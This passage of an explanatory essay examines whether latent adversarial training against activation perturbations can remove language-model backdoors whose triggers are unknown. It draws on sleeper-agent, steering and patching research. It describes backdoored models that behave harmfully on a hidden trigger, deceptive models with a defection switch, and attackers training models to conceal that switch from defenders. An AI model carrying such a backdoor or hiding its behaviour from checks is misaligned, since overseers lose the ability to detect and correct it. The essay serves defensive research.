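# Whether adversarial activation perturbations reproduce the internal state a backdoor trigger causes

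## What does a trigger change inside a model, and how do activation attacks try to imitate it?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a language model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Otherwise the model behaves normally. The trigger can be a single odd keyword, and the behaviour can be hostile language, refusal of certain requests or malicious code. The attacker plants the backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data, and fairly few are needed. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) point out in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* that the risk is especially relevant to open-weight models, which people adapt and share without the training data.

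Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method for removing a backdoor when the defender does not know the trigger. The trainer disturbs the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, until the bad behaviour appears, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The method would be easy to trust if the disturbance put the model into the same internal state as the real trigger, but whether it does is an open question.

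### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which in the models discussed here is a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B, which several of the experiments use). Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running vector at one token position is called the residual stream.

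Each layer adds to the stream twice. Its attention heads bring in information from other token positions, and then a component called the MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

Training sets a model's weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the values the model computes between input and output, and they differ with every prompt. A backdoor is stored in the weights, but its trigger is part of the prompt, so the trigger can affect the output only by changing the activations.

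In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon models, whose developers deliberately built in a harmless backdoor. A three-word Latin sequence switches the output from English to French or German. The researchers used activation patching. They ran the model once with the real trigger and once with a fake Latin one, copied activations from the first run into the second, and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. Copying began to have an effect between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, so the model's activations already represent the trigger early in the computation.

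In higher layers, particular attention heads carry the signal to switch languages. Lasnier and colleagues ranked the heads by how much each mattered to the trigger, then by how much each mattered when the preceding text really was in French or German. Depending on the model and language, three to six heads appeared in the top ten of both rankings, compared with almost none expected by chance. This backdoor therefore works to a fair extent through parts the model already had for choosing a language. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also use existing parts in this way.

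### The trigger shift

Now cut the model in two at some layer $\ell$. Call everything up to that layer $f$ and everything after it $g$. For a prompt $x$, the activations at the cut are $f(x)$ and the output is $g(f(x))$. Write $x_t$ for the same prompt with the trigger in it. The trigger shift is the difference the trigger makes at the cut:

$$\Delta = f(x_t) - f(x)$$

A trigger adds tokens, so the prompts with and without it have different lengths, and their positions do not line up for subtraction. Lasnier and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each fake trigger as many tokens as the real one. Kim and colleagues average the activations over the response tokens, with and without the trigger, and subtract the averages. The two methods measure somewhat different things, which matters when comparing results across papers.

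When the positions are aligned, $f(x) + \Delta$ equals $f(x_t)$ by definition. Since $g$ takes only these activations as input, adding $\Delta$ to the activations of a clean prompt produces exactly the triggered output without the trigger. But computing $\Delta$ requires the trigger, which the defender does not have.

### Why anyone attacks activations

Adversarial training on inputs tries to remove a suspected backdoor by searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model on them. This can fail because a trigger can be any feature of the input, and a search that misses it trains the model only on other things. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built a model that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and the backdoor persisted through safety training. Adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor, a finding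 that Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) give as part of their motivation in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

LAT searches over activations instead of prompts. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that a failure that is nearly impossible to find by trying prompts might be comparatively easy to cause by perturbing the activations, because the space of possible inputs is vast, whereas a model's inner layers represent the input in a more compressed and abstract form.

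They also use the perturbation as a stand-in for inputs that developers failed to foresee, including backdoor triggers, and are explicit that the threat they have in mind is not an attacker who can change activations directly. Resistance to perturbations therefore has little value unless it carries over to real inputs.

### One round of latent adversarial training

A round begins with an ordinary prompt $x$ and a good response $y$. The trainer runs the model on the prompt up to the cut and records $f(x)$.

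The attack then searches for a perturbation $\delta$, a vector to add to those activations. The papers call this optimisation procedure the adversary. The usual one is projected gradient descent. It starts from a small $\delta$, feeds $f(x) + \delta$ through the rest of the model, and scores the output with a loss, a single number that is high when the output is far from some reference response. It then computes the gradient, which gives how much the loss would change if each entry of $\delta$ rose slightly. Finally, it moves all the entries a small step in the direction that raises or lowers the loss, depending on the attack's objective.

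Without a limit, $\delta$ would grow until it dominated the activations, so the trainer sets a maximum length $\epsilon$. Whenever a step makes $\delta$ longer than $\epsilon$, the procedure scales it back to length $\epsilon$, which is the "projected" part of the method. With $\epsilon = 5$, for example, it multiplies a perturbation of length 8 by 5/8. The procedure repeats for a set number of steps, with the model's weights frozen throughout. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch, to lower the risk of ending up in an irrelevant part of activation space.

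Finally, the trainer holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the weights so that the model gives the good response $y$ even with $\delta$ present. The next round needs a new search for $\delta$, because the old perturbation may no longer affect the updated model. Sheshadri and colleagues also train on benign prompts without any perturbation, to keep the model from becoming less useful in ordinary use.

The two groups differ over what the adversary should aim for. Casper and colleagues use an untargeted adversary, which pushes the model away from the good response. If $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the whole procedure is

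$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Adversary and trainer fight over one quantity here. The adversary raises the loss on $y_i$, and the trainer lowers it again.

Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted adversary. It needs an example $\tilde{y}_i$ of the bad behaviour for each prompt, and looks for the perturbation that makes that response likely:

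$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

The trainer's side is unchanged and still lowers the loss on $y_i$. (In practice their adversary does both jobs at once, moving the model towards the harmful response and away from the harmless one.)

The difference matters for backdoors because an untargeted adversary succeeds if the model produces gibberish, which is also far from $y_i$. Training a model not to produce gibberish may leave its backdoor intact. A targeted adversary has to produce something like the backdoor behaviour, so someone must know roughly what that behaviour is. Sheshadri and colleagues assume the defender has a vague idea of it. For their backdoor experiments, they took the examples of bad behaviour from a separate collection of harmful text, not from the backdoored model's triggered responses. So even the targeted adversary aims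 at a kind of behaviour, with no information about how the trigger causes it.

They also compared the two adversaries on a related problem, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The untargeted version did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks. It did much worse against two, one that writes the start of the model's answer and one that searches for a string of characters to add to the end of the request.

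### Four things "reproduce" can mean

Neither objective includes $\Delta$. The adversary is scored on the model's output, so any resemblance between $\delta$ and the trigger shift would be incidental. LAT might succeed without much resemblance if it trains against perturbations so varied that the trigger shift falls somewhere among them, but this coverage argument needs separate treatment. The narrower question is whether the perturbation the adversary finds reproduces what the trigger does, and "reproduce" can mean at least four things. The Latin trigger can illustrate them, supposing that someone ran an activation attack on a Gaperon model.

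Output match means that the perturbation and the trigger produce the same behaviour. With $\delta$ added, the model continues an English passage in French, as it does after the Latin trigger words.

Direction match means $\delta$ and $\Delta$ point the same way in activation space. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. An attack on the Gaperon model would match the trigger's direction if $\delta$ had a cosine similarity near 1 with the shift that the Latin words cause.

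State match holds if $f(x) + \delta$ lies among the activations that triggered prompts produce, so that someone looking only at layer $\ell$ could not tell the perturbed English passage from one with the Latin words in it. Direction match does not guarantee state match, since a perturbation in the same direction as $\Delta$ but ten times as long moves the activations far outside the triggered ones.

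Mechanism match requires the perturbation and the trigger to produce the behaviour through the same components after the cut. For example, $\delta$ would meet this requirement if it switched the model to French through the same attention heads that Lasnier and colleagues found.

### How little output match settles

Output match is by far the easiest of the four to check, and the adversary optimises for it directly. A toy model is enough to prove that it implies none of the other three.

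Suppose the activations at the cut have only two coordinates and a clean prompt sits at (0, 0). The trigger shifts it by $\Delta$ = (2, 0). Two later components can each produce the bad output. Component A switches on when the first coordinate passes 1, and component B when the second does. No real prompt pushes the second coordinate beyond 0.5, so B never switches on in normal use. An adversary with a length limit of 2 may then settle on $\delta$ = (0, 2), which produces the same output as the trigger, but through B instead of A. The cosine between $\delta$ and $\Delta$ is 0, and the point (0, 2) is far from any triggered prompt. If the trainer now disables B, the perturbation no longer produces the bad output, but the trigger still does because A is unchanged.

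Real networks have thousands of coordinates per position, and how closely they resemble this simplified picture has to be tested empirically. Most of the relevant evidence comes from interpretability and steering research, where people alter activations for other purposes.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that perturbations in different directions can have the same effect on a model's output. A small perturbation $\delta$ to the activations changes the output by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the output with respect to the activations. If $Jv = 0$ for some vector $v$, then $\delta$ and $\delta + v$ have approximately the same effect. They argue that large models have many such vectors. In two models, they also used two unrelated methods to extract steering vectors (vectors added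 to activations to change the style or content of the output) for five traits, such as politeness and sentiment. The cosines between the two methods' vectors for the same trait ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the measured traits of the outputs hardly differed.

The argument is stronger than the experiment. Two vectors that barely affect the output will also produce nearly the same output, so the comparison is informative only to the extent that the steering worked. This concern is greatest for the pair with cosine −0.54. The argument is limited too, because it relies on a linear approximation and the perturbations in LAT need not be small. But output match requires only the same kind of text, which is a much weaker condition than identical probabilities for every token, so even more directions can satisfy it.

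The evidence on states is stronger. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three common ways of altering them. In each case the altered set was further from the natural set than natural activations are from one another, even with methods that reliably give the expected behaviour. Those methods build their alterations from the model's own natural activations. Projected gradient descent is not restricted in this way, so there is little reason to expect it to stay closer. Grant and colleagues add that leaving the natural range can be harmless, when later layers ignore the difference, or "pernicious", when it activates pathways that natural inputs never use. Component B in the toy model is a pathway of this second kind.

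In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) deliberately added such pathways to four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They designed the pathways to stay inactive on every test prompt, then ran interventions meant to flip the model's answer on simple grammatical tasks. Because they could switch the pathways off, they knew which successes had depended on them. One family of interventions finds its direction by optimisation, as LAT's adversary does. For the types of pathway that show up as unusual activity in individual units, a planted pathway accounted for more than half of the margin in 81% to 100% of that family's successes when the task was to choose between "he" and "she".

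Measuring distance from natural activations did not identify these cases. On the same task, the successes that depended on a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. A perturbation can leave the activations at layer $\ell$ close to natural ones and still work through the wrong components, so measuring distance at that layer cannot replace examining what happens after it.

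How often this happens in unmodified models is less clear. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on out-of-range activity in later units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task, for an intervention that they had barred from using the genuine direction. Their check can also miss pathways in which every unit stays within its usual range but the combination is unusual.

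A backdoored model has been tampered with so that it contains a pathway that stays inactive on ordinary prompts. The planted models are therefore a closer comparison than the clean ones. A search that tends to end up in dormant pathways would help a defender using LAT, but only if it finds the pathway the trigger uses.

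## Why might activation attacks cover every state a trigger can cause?

According to the coverage argument, if an adversary could eventually find every harmful state that a trigger can produce, a trainer could remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger by making the model behave well in all of those states. It would then not matter that some perturbations work through the wrong components, and no single perturbation would have to resemble the trigger shift. The argument began as a proposal about inputs and was later extended to activations.

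### Describing an input instead of finding one

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the starting idea in a 2019 essay, *Worst-case guarantees*. He wanted a model that never behaves unacceptably, even on inputs nobody tried during training. Evan Hubinger developed the proposal further in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). In both accounts, "acceptable" is a low bar that allows honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting.

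Ordinary adversarial training cannot always make a model meet even this standard. Christiano gives the example of a model that behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. The model can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but an adversary can't produce such an input without factoring the number, which is infeasible even if the adversary knows exactly how the model works. Adversarial training therefore never triggers the bad behavior, and the model misbehaves if someone publishes the factors after deployment.

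Hubinger points out that the same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. Many backdoor triggers are like this. A model can easily recognise three particular tokens, but a search for them in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 33 trillion possible sequences to cover.

Christiano's answer was to relax the adversary's task from producing a bad input to describing one. He calls the description a pseudo-input. In the example, the pseudo-input could be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Anyone who understood the model's internals could tell from this description that the model would misbehave, without seeing the factors. Training against such descriptions is called relaxed adversarial training.

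Christiano set two conditions for a workable class of pseudo-inputs. It must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if it fails on any, the adversary must be able to find one of those easily. The first condition rules out descriptions that assume the failure they are supposed to test for. By Hubinger's account, Christiano would allow "an input that contains X" but not a description of whatever inputs would make the model want to kill everyone.

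Hubinger's formalisation treats a pseudo-input as a predicate $\alpha$, a statement that is true or false of each input $x$. Let $C(M,x)$ mean that model $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$. For inputs drawn from deployment, he approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour by

$$P\big(C(M,x)\big) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

and trains the model with an estimate of the right-hand side as a penalty. In the RSA example, the first factor is the chance that the primes turn up in an input, and the second is close to 1. Descriptions that assume the failure no longer need a ban, since for a well-behaved model the first factor is close to zero.

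The product on the right is the probability that an input fits the description and also makes the model misbehave. It can't exceed the true probability of misbehavior, and it equals that probability only if a single allowed description covers essentially all the bad inputs. If every allowed description is too narrow, the penalty understates the risk. The same concern applies to whether the perturbation set is large enough.

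Someone still has to estimate the second factor without being able to sample the inputs in question. Hubinger proposes using an amplified version of the model to do this, which in the simplest case is a human who can consult the model. The human would need tools for seeing how the model works inside, and Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without such transparency.

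### Jermyn's Surgeon

Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed a version that needs much less understanding of the model. It calls the model being trained the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. The Surgeon searches for a change to the Agent's activations, such as adding 5 to one neuron, that raises the Agent's loss. The trainer then updates the Agent to withstand that change.

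This is essentially the round of LAT described earlier, except that Jermyn doesn't specify the search method. The Surgeon could follow the gradient, or it could generate random edits and use another optimisation procedure to pick out the damaging ones. Jermyn wants the Surgeon to be much simpler than the Agent, because a sophisticated Surgeon might develop its own aims and train the Agent to serve them.

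His main example is again a model that defects, or turns to bad behaviour, only when it receives the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Somewhere in the middle of such a model, he supposes, there is a switch that causes the defection. The Surgeon does not have to solve the problem, only to find the switch and flip it. In the notation used earlier, the hard computation takes place in $f$, and the adversary skips it by editing the result before $g$ begins. (The cut has to come after the model has checked the solution. At an earlier layer there is no switch yet, and the edit would have to imitate the solution itself.)

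Adding $\delta$ to the activations of prompt $x$ can be read as specifying the pseudo-input "an input whose activations at layer $\ell$ are $f(x) + \delta$". Hubinger would weight this pseudo-input by how likely such an input is in deployment. LAT drops the weight, so a perturbation counts in full even if the input it describes is very rare or does not exist. Only the limits on the perturbation then keep the adversary reasonable.

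Christiano's first condition makes some limits on the Surgeon's edits necessary. Jermyn imagines training a language model never to output the word "kill". A Surgeon that can edit the final layer freely can always force the word out, whatever the model has learned, so the training makes no progress. He would therefore keep the Surgeon away from the last few layers and restrict both the number and the size of its edits. But each restriction makes it more likely that the Surgeon can't produce the internal change that a real trigger causes.

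### The argument as a proof

Let $S$ be the perturbation set. Let $x_t$ be a prompt that contains the trigger, and let $x$ be the same prompt with the trigger replaced by an equal number of neutral tokens, so that token positions match. The argument has three premises.

1. Containment: for every prompt and every trigger, the trigger shift $\Delta = f(x_t) - f(x)$ lies in $S$.
2. Complete search: if any $\delta$ in $S$ makes the model behave badly, the adversary finds one. Training continues until the adversary finds none, so $g(f(x) + \delta)$ is acceptable for every $\delta$ in $S$.
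3. Sufficiency of the layer state: the activations at the cut fix all later computation, so the output on $x_t$ is $g(f(x_t))$.

The definition of the trigger shift gives $g(f(x_t)) = g(f(x) + \Delta)$. Containment means that $\Delta$ is in $S$, and the model behaves acceptably under every perturbation in $S$, so it behaves acceptably on the triggered prompt.

There is also a version in terms of loss, which is closer to what LAT computes. If $y$ is the good response, then containment and the third premise give

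$$L\big(g(f(x_t)),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

so by pushing down the worst loss over the perturbation set, the trainer also pushes down a ceiling on the loss under the trigger.

The proof holds even if the adversary's $\delta$ does not resemble $\Delta$. In the two-coordinate toy model from the previous section, one round of training disabled component B but left the backdoor intact, because the trigger worked through component A. With B disabled, a complete search over the same set must find a perturbation that switches on A. Once the trainer disables A too, the trigger no longer works. A mismatch in one round is therefore harmless if the search is complete and the rounds continue.

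Containment is sufficient for this result but not necessary. If the limit in the toy model is 1.5, the trigger shift of length 2 lies outside the allowed set. The adversary can still switch on component A, which needs only a first coordinate above 1, and training against that perturbation may also disable A for the real trigger. If the limit is 0.9, no allowed perturbation switches on either component, so even an exhaustive search finds nothing and training leaves the backdoor intact.

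### What an experiment can check

The third premise follows from the architecture if the "state" includes every token position in both the prompt and the response. Later layers compute from the residual stream, and their attention heads read from many positions. The model also runs again for each new token, and while the trigger is in the context, the early layers can carry information from it to every response position. A perturbation confined to the prompt therefore leaves out part of the trigger shift. A researcher can test this premise by copying all the activations at one layer from a triggered run into a clean one. The outputs should be identical apart from rounding errors.

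A researcher who planted the backdoor, and so knows the trigger, can test containment by measuring the trigger shift on many prompts and checking whether it stays within the limits. The result covers only the triggers and prompts tested, but the premise is about all of them. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test.

Experiments can show that a search missed a bad perturbation, but they can't show that it missed none, because a later search might still find one. Projected gradient descent returns some perturbation $\hat\delta$ whose loss is at most the maximum over $S$. The loss under the trigger is also at most that maximum, but it may be far higher than the loss under $\hat\delta$. Training also covers only a finite number of prompts, and good behaviour on the rest depends on generalisation.

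A targeted adversary weakens the conclusion further because it looks only for perturbations that make one kind of bad response likely. Even if a complete search showed that no allowed perturbation produces that kind of response, the trigger might produce another kind.

Training can make the search less reliable. A commenter on Jermyn's post asked why the procedure would not push the Agent towards "encrypted" internals, where the Surgeon can no longer find anything to flip. Jermyn agreed that it pushes towards internals that are harder to attack, and hoped that this would mean real robustness. A follow-up comment suggested that "encrypted" might just mean too hard for this particular Surgeon, and he accepted that this can happen. A search that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence after LAT than before it, because the training has selected for models on which that search fails.

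Containment can also conflict with keeping the model useful. If two ordinary prompts, $x$ and $x'$, need different answers but their activations differ by less than the limit $\epsilon$, then $f(x') - f(x)$ is an allowed perturbation of $x$. Adding it gives exactly the activations of $x'$. LAT trains the model to give the answer to $x$ at those activations, while ordinary training trains it to give the answer to $x'$. To contain the trigger shifts without this conflict, $\epsilon$ must be at least as large as the longest trigger shift but smaller than the distance between the activations of any two ordinary prompts that need different answers, and there may be no such value.

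Christiano's notion of acceptability would ease the conflict, because it counts a harmless answer to the wrong question as acceptable. A model could therefore be acceptable throughout a large set without giving the same response everywhere in it. But the LAT objectives described earlier train the model towards a particular good response, which is stricter than the proof requires.

### Is the search easier among activations?

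All of this assumes that a search over activations can succeed where a search over inputs fails. Casper and colleagues call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks. In optimisation, a relaxation enlarges the set of options while keeping all the original ones. Latent attacks without a size limit fit this definition because, for any input of the same length, some $\delta$ makes $f(x) + \delta$ equal to that input's activations. Latent attacks with a size limit may not fit it, because the activations of some real inputs may be too far from $f(x)$. Calling the limited attack a relaxation therefore assumes that it can reach the activations of every such input.

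Attacks on inner layers may be easier to find if, as hypothesized earlier, those layers hold a more compressed and abstract version of the input. An attack there might activate the circuitry behind a failure without any input that triggers the failure. Having more options does not in itself make the search easier.

"Compressed" may mean that only a small part of the activation space matters to the task. If a model represents "the trigger is present" along a single direction, then one well-chosen step could replace a search through trillions of token sequences. The word cannot refer to the raw amount of information, because activations hold far more of it than tokens do. Llama-2-7B picks each token from a vocabulary of 32,000, which takes about 15 bits to specify, whereas its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at each position, or 65,536 bits at the usual 16 bits per number.

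Activations are also easier to search in practice. They vary continuously, so the adversary can follow a gradient, which it cannot do directly with discrete tokens. This advantage is not specific to the inner layers, because token embeddings, the vectors into which the model first converts its tokens, are continuous too. In their language experiments, Casper and colleagues compared LAT with adversarial training on embeddings, and none of the methods searched over actual text. Those experiments can show whether deeper layers are a better place to attack than the embeddings, but they do not test the hypothesis that a failure is easier to find among activations than among real prompts.

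One commenter under Jermyn's post rejected the premise, writing that selectively modifying a model's inner state is no easier than finding adversarial inputs. The commenter gave no argument, but the cryptographic example does not refute the claim. The example shows that the switch is easy to flip once the Surgeon has found it, but not that the switch is easy to find.

### The doubt about continuity

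The first commenter under Jermyn's post noted that the proposal seems to need deception to be "fairly continuous". A model would have to be a little deceptive before it is very deceptive, and small changes to its activations would reveal the problem in that early stage. More capable models might skip that stage. Jermyn agreed that this is an assumption and said that whether it holds depends partly on the training, since a model assembled from pre-trained pieces could probably become deceptive more suddenly than one trained from scratch. He also liked the commenter's suggestion of training the Surgeon in step with the Agent or giving it more computing power.

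That exchange is about change over the course of training. A later commenter raised the same doubt about the activations themselves, suggesting that bad behaviour might not be a continuous function of them. The commenter also objected that small edits to the activations may be unable to trigger behaviour that requires a large edit. Jermyn's answer discussed how to set the limit on edit size but did not address continuity.

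Taken literally, the second version is wrong for standard networks, because their output probabilities vary continuously with their activations. But a continuous function can be flat over a wide region and then rise steeply, which is enough to make a gradient search fail. Suppose a component contributes nothing until some activation $a$ exceeds 1, and contributes $a - 1$ after that. Below 1 the slope is zero, so an adversary that starts with a small $\delta$ can't detect the component from the gradient, even if a perturbation well within the limit would switch it on.

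Random edits, Jermyn's other option, do not need a gradient, but they work poorly in high dimensions. A random vector of length $\epsilon$ in 4,096 dimensions has a typical component of $\epsilon/64$ along any given direction. To push one such direction past a threshold of 1, a typical random edit would need a length of about 64, while a well-aimed edit needs a length just over 1. The coverage proof does not use continuity, so this doubt applies only to the premise that the search is complete. How serious the doubt is depends on whether real backdoors switch on abruptly or leave a gradient for the adversary to follow.

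Jermyn hoped to avoid the hardest version of this search. He expected early deception to look like a circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour, and he wanted the Surgeon to find that switch before the model developed a more inscrutable structure. He thought LAT could not make a model safe once its deception was robust. Someone who downloads a backdoored model can't intervene that early, because the attacker finished the backdoor before the defender's training began. Training on an ordinary poisoned dataset doesn't specifically reward hiding the switch, so the search may still be feasible, but an attacker who expected LAT could also train the model to conceal it.

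## Do activation attacks reach states that no real input produces?

An activation state is reachable if some real input produces it. The coverage proof requires a perturbation set large enough to contain every trigger shift, but a set that large also contains a vast number of unreachable states. The objection is that a model's behaviour in those states has no bearing on its behaviour with real prompts, so training on them could leave a backdoor intact.

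### How few states are reachable

Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token prompts, which can produce at most that many different states at any layer. Each state consists of 4,096 numbers at each of ten positions. If these are real numbers, the reachable states are isolated points in a continuous space. Even at 16 bits per number, there are roughly $10^{197{,}000}$ possible combinations. A perturbation chosen without regard to the reachable states will almost certainly create a state that no ten-token prompt produces.

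In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that the probability of steered activations exactly matching those of any unsteered prompt is zero. Their proof covers steering vectors drawn at random and those computed as the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts.

They also searched for matching prompts in three models of about one billion parameters or fewer. The search goes through the positions in order and tries every token in the vocabulary at each. It recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first position for every prompt and every model. That failure is quite conclusive, because activations in these models depend only on the current and earlier tokens. At the first position, they depend on the first token alone, and the search tried every possible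 one.

Casper and colleagues concede in a footnote that latent adversarial training (LAT) can reach states that no real input produces, since the mappings between layers are typically not surjective. They consider this an advantage because it gives LAT a chance to address failures that developers have not identified.

Exact reachability is too strict a test, though. The theorem applies to a perturbation of length 0.000001 as well as one of length 10, and the smaller one would hardly affect later layers. A better test for LAT is whether some input produces a state close enough to the perturbed one that the rest of the model responds in the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave such near matches to future work.

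Their experiments suggest that the closest state a real prompt can reach does not share the steered behaviour. When they picked the token at each position whose activations were closest to the steered ones, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it does without steering. This search only considered prompts of the same length. To test longer ones, they put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before a request. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B began to comply, as it does under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. This is weaker evidence, because a long prefix changes the activations in many ways unrelated to compliance.

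The theorem also doesn't rule out the perturbation a defender most wants, the shift in activations that the trigger causes, because a real input containing the trigger produces the resulting state. Mishra and colleagues prove that a steering vector built to match another prompt's activations at one position will almost surely fail to match them at the next, but they assume the same vector is used at every position, whereas a LAT perturbation can vary by position. The right perturbation therefore exists, but the adversary's objective doesn't specifically favor it.

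### When unreachable states do harm

A perturbation set can contain states that no input produces. If the search is complete, these extra states only add training effort and may reduce ordinary performance somewhat. The coverage proof is at risk only if the set lacks a state that the trigger produces.

But in practice the search is incomplete, and projected gradient descent is not biased toward reachable states. It may even be biased away from them. A model's original training shaped its responses only to states that training inputs produced, so failures in other states could be common and easy to find. Casper and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Fort, which found that language models are very sensitive to perturbations of their activations.

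Suppose an adversary can reach the bad behaviour by 1,000 separate routes, one of which the trigger uses, and each round of training finds and closes a different one. If the adversary is equally likely to find any of them, 200 rounds give a 20% chance of closing the trigger's route. If it tends to find the routes with the steepest gradient and the trigger's is not among them, the chance may be close to zero. In both cases the trainer sees 200 attacks found and defeated. The chance is higher if one update closes many routes at once, which is plausible where the routes share later components.

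Mishra and colleagues give an example of a model whose behaviour in steered states poorly predicts its behaviour under a text attack. They forced the model's answers to 572 harmful requests to begin with the word "Here". This bypassed refusal on 93% of requests in the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on none in a version trained with LAT. Steering against refusal still worked on 91% of requests in the LAT version, compared with 99% in the ordinary one, so a developer who looked only at steering would have concluded that LAT had achieved little. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, which is a crude measure.

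Backdoors pose the opposite danger, that a model could resist the perturbations and still respond to its trigger. The comparison does not test for this, but it weakens the assumption that robustness in one kind of state carries over to the other.

### Effects through unused pathways

Much of the evidence on how readily a search over activations finds routes that real inputs never use comes from a form of activation patching. In this method, researchers copy only the part of the activations that lies along a single direction, which they train to change the output as much as possible.

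Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input, a number $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is zero for every input.

When the network runs on an input of 1, its hidden units hold (1, 0, 1). On an input of 3, they hold (3, 0, 3). Suppose we patch the first run by copying in only the component of the second run that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0). The hidden units now hold (2, 1, 1). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3. But the change in output comes entirely through the second unit, which no real input activates. The first unit differs between the two runs without affecting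 the output, and the patch turns that difference into activity in the second unit.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences that mention Mary and John and then say that John gave something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". The researchers trained a direction in one MLP's activations to carry information about the order of the names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Copying along the learned direction removed 46.7% of the preference, while copying all of the MLP's activations strengthened it by 8%. The MLP's output weights map part of the learned direction to zero, and copying along that part alone had no effect. But when the researchers removed that part from the direction, the patch's effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. As in the small network, the patch depended on combining a part that has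 no effect on its own with a part that is normally almost inactive.

Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream, where LAT usually intervenes, is less prone to this. Patching along a learned direction there removed 140.7% of the preference (above 100%, the model favours the wrong name on average). It still removed 127.5% after they took out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output of the relevant weights. This offers limited reassurance about LAT, because a patch moves the activations only as far along the chosen direction as two real runs differ, and a LAT adversary isn't restricted in that way.

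*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) helps show how common such effects are. At 18,221 sites in six small models, it compares copying the whole residual-stream state with copying it only along a learned direction. Copying along the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the sites. In one film review, copying the whole state at the verb moved the model's answer 9% as much as switching the entire input did, while copying along the learned direction moved it 86% as much.

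Tanyel and Ayvaz show that one part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole state simply because the rest pushes the output the other way, so a larger effect does not prove that a dormant pathway is involved. They also note that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway reading of Makelov and colleagues' results. Stronger evidence comes from the 4,300 sites where the learned direction had a significant positive effect but copying the whole state did not, even in combination with another part of the sentence. The median effect at these sites was only 4% of the effect of switching the input, but one in ten exceeded 43%.

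Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. In the last state before the output, directions trained with a loss that keeps rewarding a larger effect typically moved the output 1.6 to 3 times as far as switching the input did. When they changed the loss to target the effect of switching the input, the directions typically came within 3% of that effect. The objective of LAT's adversary also rewards a larger effect, so the adversary is likely to overshoot too. Targeting the trigger's own effect instead would require having the trigger.

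Even a shift computed entirely from natural activations can change a network's output through a unit that no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts four inputs into two classes, A and B, with two inputs in each. When they added the average difference between the classes to the activations of both B inputs, the network classified both as A. One changed class through a unit that a real A input uses, but the other did so through a unit that is inactive on all four natural inputs. By the same reasoning, an adversary that found the exact average shift caused by a trigger could still change the output on an individual prompt through a pathway the trigger doesn't use.

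### Why equal lengths can mean very different states

LAT limits the length of a perturbation, but length is a poor measure of how unusual a state is. Suppose that activations are normally distributed and vary independently along two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. A limit of 5 allows a perturbation of length 5 from the average along either direction. Along the first, this is half a standard deviation, and most natural states lie further out. Along the second, it is five standard deviations, and fewer than one natural state in a million lies that far out.

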